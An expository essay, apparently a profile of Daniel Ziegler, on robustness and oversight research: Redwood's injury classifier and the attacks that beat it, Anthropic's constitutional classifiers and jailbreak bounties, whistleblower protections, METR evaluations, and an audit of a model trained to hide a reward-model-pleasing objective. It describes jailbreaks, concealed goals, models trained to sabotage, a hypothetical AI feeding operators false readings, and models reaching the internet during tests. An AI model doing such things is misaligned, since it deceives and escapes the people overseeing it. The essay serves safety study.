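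The team also found that the classifier had barely learned from its adversarial examples. With the threshold set at 0.5, the natural dividing line, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back for validation as harmless, although labellers had marked 79% of the training rewrites as injurious. Training had raised the scores of such examples enough to exceed a threshold of 0.002, but they remained far below 0.5. Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to give higher scores to text in the contractors' style, without becoming more reliable on other text. If so, the doubled attack times overstate the improvement.

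Ziegler's first proposed remedy is to change the definition of failure. The team had told labellers to count ambiguous cases as injuries, which made sense for training but meant that the tests also judged the classifier on those cases. A miscommunication with the labelling company made this worse by removing the "Unsure" option from the test. As with the 2019 summaries, part of the problem was what the researchers had asked labellers to do. Ziegler told Filan that he would rather define catastrophe narrowly and train the model to avoid a wider set of cases around it, which would give a safety margin.

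Redwood also wanted to train on the worst failures. It had asked contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a remark that someone had made a job look easy "yesterday" implied that this person had slit a throat the day before. The classifier never trained on blatant failures like the exploding eyes, so it is not surprising that it still missed them. Paying contractors to write about more serious injuries would have given it better training examples.

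Retraining the classifier more often would probably have helped too. The team updated it only once while collecting tool-assisted rewrites, and many contractors found a trick that worked and kept using it. With many small rounds, the classifier would have learned each trick quickly, and contractors would have had to find new ones. Eventually, only examples that looked just like ordinary text would have gotten past the classifier, and training on those would have improved it on ordinary text as well.

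The last change was to choose tasks where causing a catastrophe takes skill. The injury classifier could fail just because it did not understand a sentence. A bigger model would have made fewer such mistakes, but researchers would have learned little about alignment from that. The catastrophes that worried Ziegler, such as an AI system hacking its own data centre and feeding its operators false readings, require a series of competent actions. A system able to do that should also be able to refrain, given the right incentives. Redwood could have studied something closer to this by counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself to avoid them.

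A reader asked what "the right incentives" meant. A system that can avoid a catastrophe will not necessarily do so, and training can discourage catastrophic behaviour only if somebody finds an example of it or something close to it. Finding such examples had proved to be the hard part.

Quintin Pope, another reader, tried the exploding-eyes snippet on GPT-3. GPT-3 missed the injury when asked directly whether the text contained one, but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Redwood replied that a different model would be expected to catch an attack built against this particular classifier. A fair test would attack GPT-3 with the same tools and measure how long it took to make it fail. Pope's result does suggest that some of the classifier's failures came from limited understanding, which the team had already conceded.

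A later comment praised the team for admitting that it had overstated its results and for learning from the mistake. The team took its weak results as evidence that nobody should expect to get robustness easily "while making lots of mistakes". It did not conclude that adversarial training fails, since its own choices might explain the results.

Redwood stopped working on the injury filter. Making all these changes would have meant starting almost from scratch, and the team thought it could learn faster on toy tasks where a simple program can recognise a catastrophe. It planned to use these tasks to test its diagnosis, including whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones and how often a model needs updating.

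### Filters in use since 2025

AI companies have since deployed similar filters, though against human misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models wrote the filters' training examples from a list of rules about what to allow and block. The main test was whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field.

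Nobody found a universal jailbreak for a prototype in more than 3,000 hours of trying, although participants extracted some harmful information. That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. It raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that one universal jailbreak was found in a bounty programme.

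The successor system costs much less to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that the system flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic. The injury filter rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but this mattered little because the generator could try again. A user whose legitimate chemistry question was blocked would get no answer, so Anthropic could tolerate far fewer mistaken rejections.

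In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability in the new system and no universal jailbreak. Testers of the older design had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The new rate is lower, but with so few discoveries the comparison is nearly as uncertain as Redwood's comparison of two misses with three. If the new system were no better than the old one, testers would still find at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time, assuming that attempts are independent and equally skilled.

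Attackers differ in skill. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 attempts against an intermediate version of the system and found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the programme found several, with substantial effort and automated tools.

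## The Right to Warn letter and checks on AI companies

The public knows how the injury filter failed because Redwood Research published its mistakes. A company with a product to sell has less reason to do that, and outsiders usually can't repeat its internal tests. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking the companies to let staff speak about risks. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Ziegler signed as "formerly OpenAI". Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

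Ziegler's signature shows that he supported the joint text, but not which demands he cared about most or whether he had a particular incident in mind.

### What the signatories asked for

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees could fill this gap, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the company. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

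They asked companies for four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding financial benefits that the employee has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
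4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The first demand was a response to press reports in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their vested shares. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements.

Under the fourth, employees should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. Until then, they remain free to go to the public. They should never release confidential information unnecessarily.

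### A disputed test

Suppose an employee helps test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and company policy requires stronger safeguards if it solves half the tasks. The official test allows one attempt per task, and the model solves 10%. The employee thinks this understates the danger, because a real attacker can try again. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

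Under the first and third commitments, she could publicly criticise single-attempt testing in general at any time. To report the actual figures, she would first use the anonymous process to send the test settings and logs to the board, a regulator and the independent organisation. If the company reruns the test and acts on the result, the matter is resolved. If nothing happens, she could publish the two scores without retaliation, leaving out the prompts and attack code, which the public doesn't need. At a company with no adequate process, she could publish straight away.

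The signatories did not say how long she must wait, or who decides that the process has failed. The board might reply within a week that it had considered her figures and thought one attempt a fair test, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as a failure. Anonymity would also give her little protection if only three people had access to the logs.

### Trade secrets

OpenAI responded that it supported rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns. A company hotline meets only part of the second commitment, which also calls for a way to raise concerns with regulators and an independent organisation.

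The more serious objection is that an employee who misjudges a risk may publish confidential information, which nobody can take back. That information could help competitors or people who want to misuse the model. A company that fears leaks may also share its test results with fewer staff, so fewer people could notice a problem.

The signatories had anticipated some of this, accepting that companies may protect trade secrets and that employees should try a confidential process first. These concessions address the worry about casual leaks well, but they don't settle cases where the evidence is itself a trade secret. In the example, the employee's best evidence might be a prompting method that the company regards as valuable property. The independent organisation matters most in such cases, because its experts could rerun the test without publishing the method.

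### Laws and company policies since 2024

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. In the October 2024 version, the company promised that any non-disparagement clause would allow people to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists, according to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. This meets the part of the letter's first commitment that deals with agreements, though the promise doesn't mention vested shares. The post's author wished Anthropic would stop using such clauses altogether.

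California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and give the employee who made a report monthly updates. These rules partly meet the first two commitments. They protect only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the tester in the example would qualify, but a colleague in sales who saw the logs probably wouldn't. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the tester might have a breach of the law to report if the company had published the 10% score as evidence of safety.

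Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill covers current and former employees and contractors. It protects reports of serious dangers to public safety even when no law has been broken, the gap the signatories had complained about. It also prevents companies from using contracts to remove these protections. The bill covers reports made to the government or within the company, but not to the public.

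European law comes closest to the fourth commitment. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel for breaches of the AI Act in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower directive was due to cover such breaches from August 2026. The directive protects people who go public if they have reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action within a set period, normally three months. It also protects them if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The letter has nearly the same order of steps but sets no deadline, while the directive applies only to breaches of EU law.

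### Warnings from staff in 2026

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report published in November, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared executives would put profits first. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

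Staff at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Doing so would strengthen the letter's argument, because no customer or outside researcher could notice when a company had misjudged such a model.

Some people have spoken more openly. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A day later, more than 1,200 had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Fortune (2026) reported the warnings of a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic and said that senior employees were the most worried.

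Ziegler also signed this statement, as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. His name is in a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. In that copy, 24% of signatories are anonymous, compared with 46% for the 2024 letter. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the 2026 statement, so employees who added their names were agreeing with their bosses. The lower share of anonymous signatories therefore doesn't show that criticising an employer has become safer.

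### Measuring what a model can do

A right to warn is useful only if somebody has evidence worth reporting, and Ziegler has worked on producing it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 2025 METR study he co-authored, measures a model by the length of the software tasks it can finish. The researchers timed skilled people on tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

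P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *t* is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With illustrative values of *h* = 60 minutes and β = 0.7, the model would complete about 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. That score is long out of date, but the method still gives risk assessors a common scale. A model that usually fails at tasks longer than an hour is unlikely to carry out a sabotage plan that would take a skilled person a week. This inference is weaker if the plan can tolerate failed attempts, since a 20% success rate may then be enough. The tasks also had clear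 instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks.

Like the score in the hypothetical test, a time horizon depends on elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to get the best performance from a model. Better prompts, tools or repeated attempts can raise the time horizon without any change to the model.

### "Significant under-elicitation"

Ziegler joined a dispute about elicitation in the discussion of Anthropic's October 2024 policy. Anthropic had said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disputed this. In an earlier test report, Anthropic had said it expected that it had substantially under-elicited the model, and in the new announcement it admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts.

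Ziegler, writing as dmz, said he had been involved in updating and implementing the policy. He agreed with the critic that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but defended the decision on the grounds that the model was far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across them. The critic had already agreed that the risk of crossing a threshold was low.

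This defence is reasonable for a weak model, because a model that fails nearly every step of a dangerous task probably won't become competent with a better prompt. But someone still has to estimate how much elicitation would improve performance, and that estimate matters more as models approach the thresholds.

Small tests add another uncertainty. Anthropic's original policy set the threshold for autonomous capabilities at passing half of the tasks of a certain kind, and the company tested this with five tasks. One commenter pointed out that a model above the threshold on such tasks in general could easily pass only two of the five. A model that passes 60% of such tasks would pass two or fewer out of five about 32% of the time. The company may have offset this by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries.

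Other readers objected that the 2024 policy had replaced a test score with a private judgment. The post's author complained that the procedure for major decisions was little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding, and wanted strong outside auditing. A fixed score is easier to check, but the five-task example shows that it can be a poor measure of danger. The same author later accepted that detailed promises about safeguards could waste resources, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best. But if the promises are flexible, outsiders have little to check unless someone independent sees the evidence.

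### Reviewing a company's risk report

The 2024 policy required internal review, as the leader of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team explained in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. Ziegler and Hubinger's review of the 2025 sabotage report is an example. An Anthropic speaker said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had the same information as the people who wrote the report, checked their facts and redid much of the analysis.

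Bowman and colleagues concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low, but not completely negligible, risk of sabotage contributing to a later catastrophe. The internal reviewers and METR both endorsed that conclusion but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. Bowman's team revised the report several times in response, but left some disagreements unresolved so they could publish.

METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic. METR (2025) said it received the unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Its questions exposed a misunderstanding inside Anthropic about whether training might have discouraged the model from revealing harmful plans in its written reasoning. Anthropic changed its training practices partly as a result. This is good evidence that outside reviewers can find things the company has missed.

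But METR also received a draft of the internal review, so the two verdicts are not fully independent. The same was true of its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR (2026) also saw five passages redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic said that its Stress-Testing team and many of its technical employees could also read redacted passages. If many employees can read a report, someone is more likely to notice a misleading claim, and the Right to Warn commitments would then protect that person.

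Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2026, moved away from presenting the company's plans as hard commitments and relies heavily on published risk reports. The August 2026 report covers capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and the overall level of each risk, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management, could have requested an external review of that report but had not done so. Much of the critics' objection therefore still applies, because the company makes the central judgment and outsiders cannot always check it.

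### Can auditors find a hidden goal?

Even reviewers with full access could miss a model that behaves well because it is being tested. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Ziegler and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective and tested how well other people could find it.

They first trained the model on invented documents describing about fifty supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors and not to reveal that it was doing so. It also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggested it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

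Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it or what its objective was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and didn't find the objective.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to make the model reveal its secret, and used sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding recognisable concepts in a network's internal activity. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation was also useful, because its training to keep the secret had less effect there.

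The experiment had only four teams, so it can't show how much each kind of access helped, and the fourth team might have failed for other reasons. The researchers had also put documents about the secret in the training data, where the teams could find them. If a model developed a bad goal by accident, its training data might contain no such documents. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on auditors who can only talk to a model, which is all most outsiders can do.

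Anthropic has since begun testing whether its own pre-release audits would catch a dangerous model. In a preliminary study, its researchers trained three models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data and making harmful changes to code. But these models sabotaged overtly, so they should be easier to catch than a model that hides what it is doing.

In several incidents in 2026, a configuration error let Claude models reach the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic then signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks to investigate and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators, much as the 2024 signatories had wanted, although the company chose the investigator and agreed to the terms.
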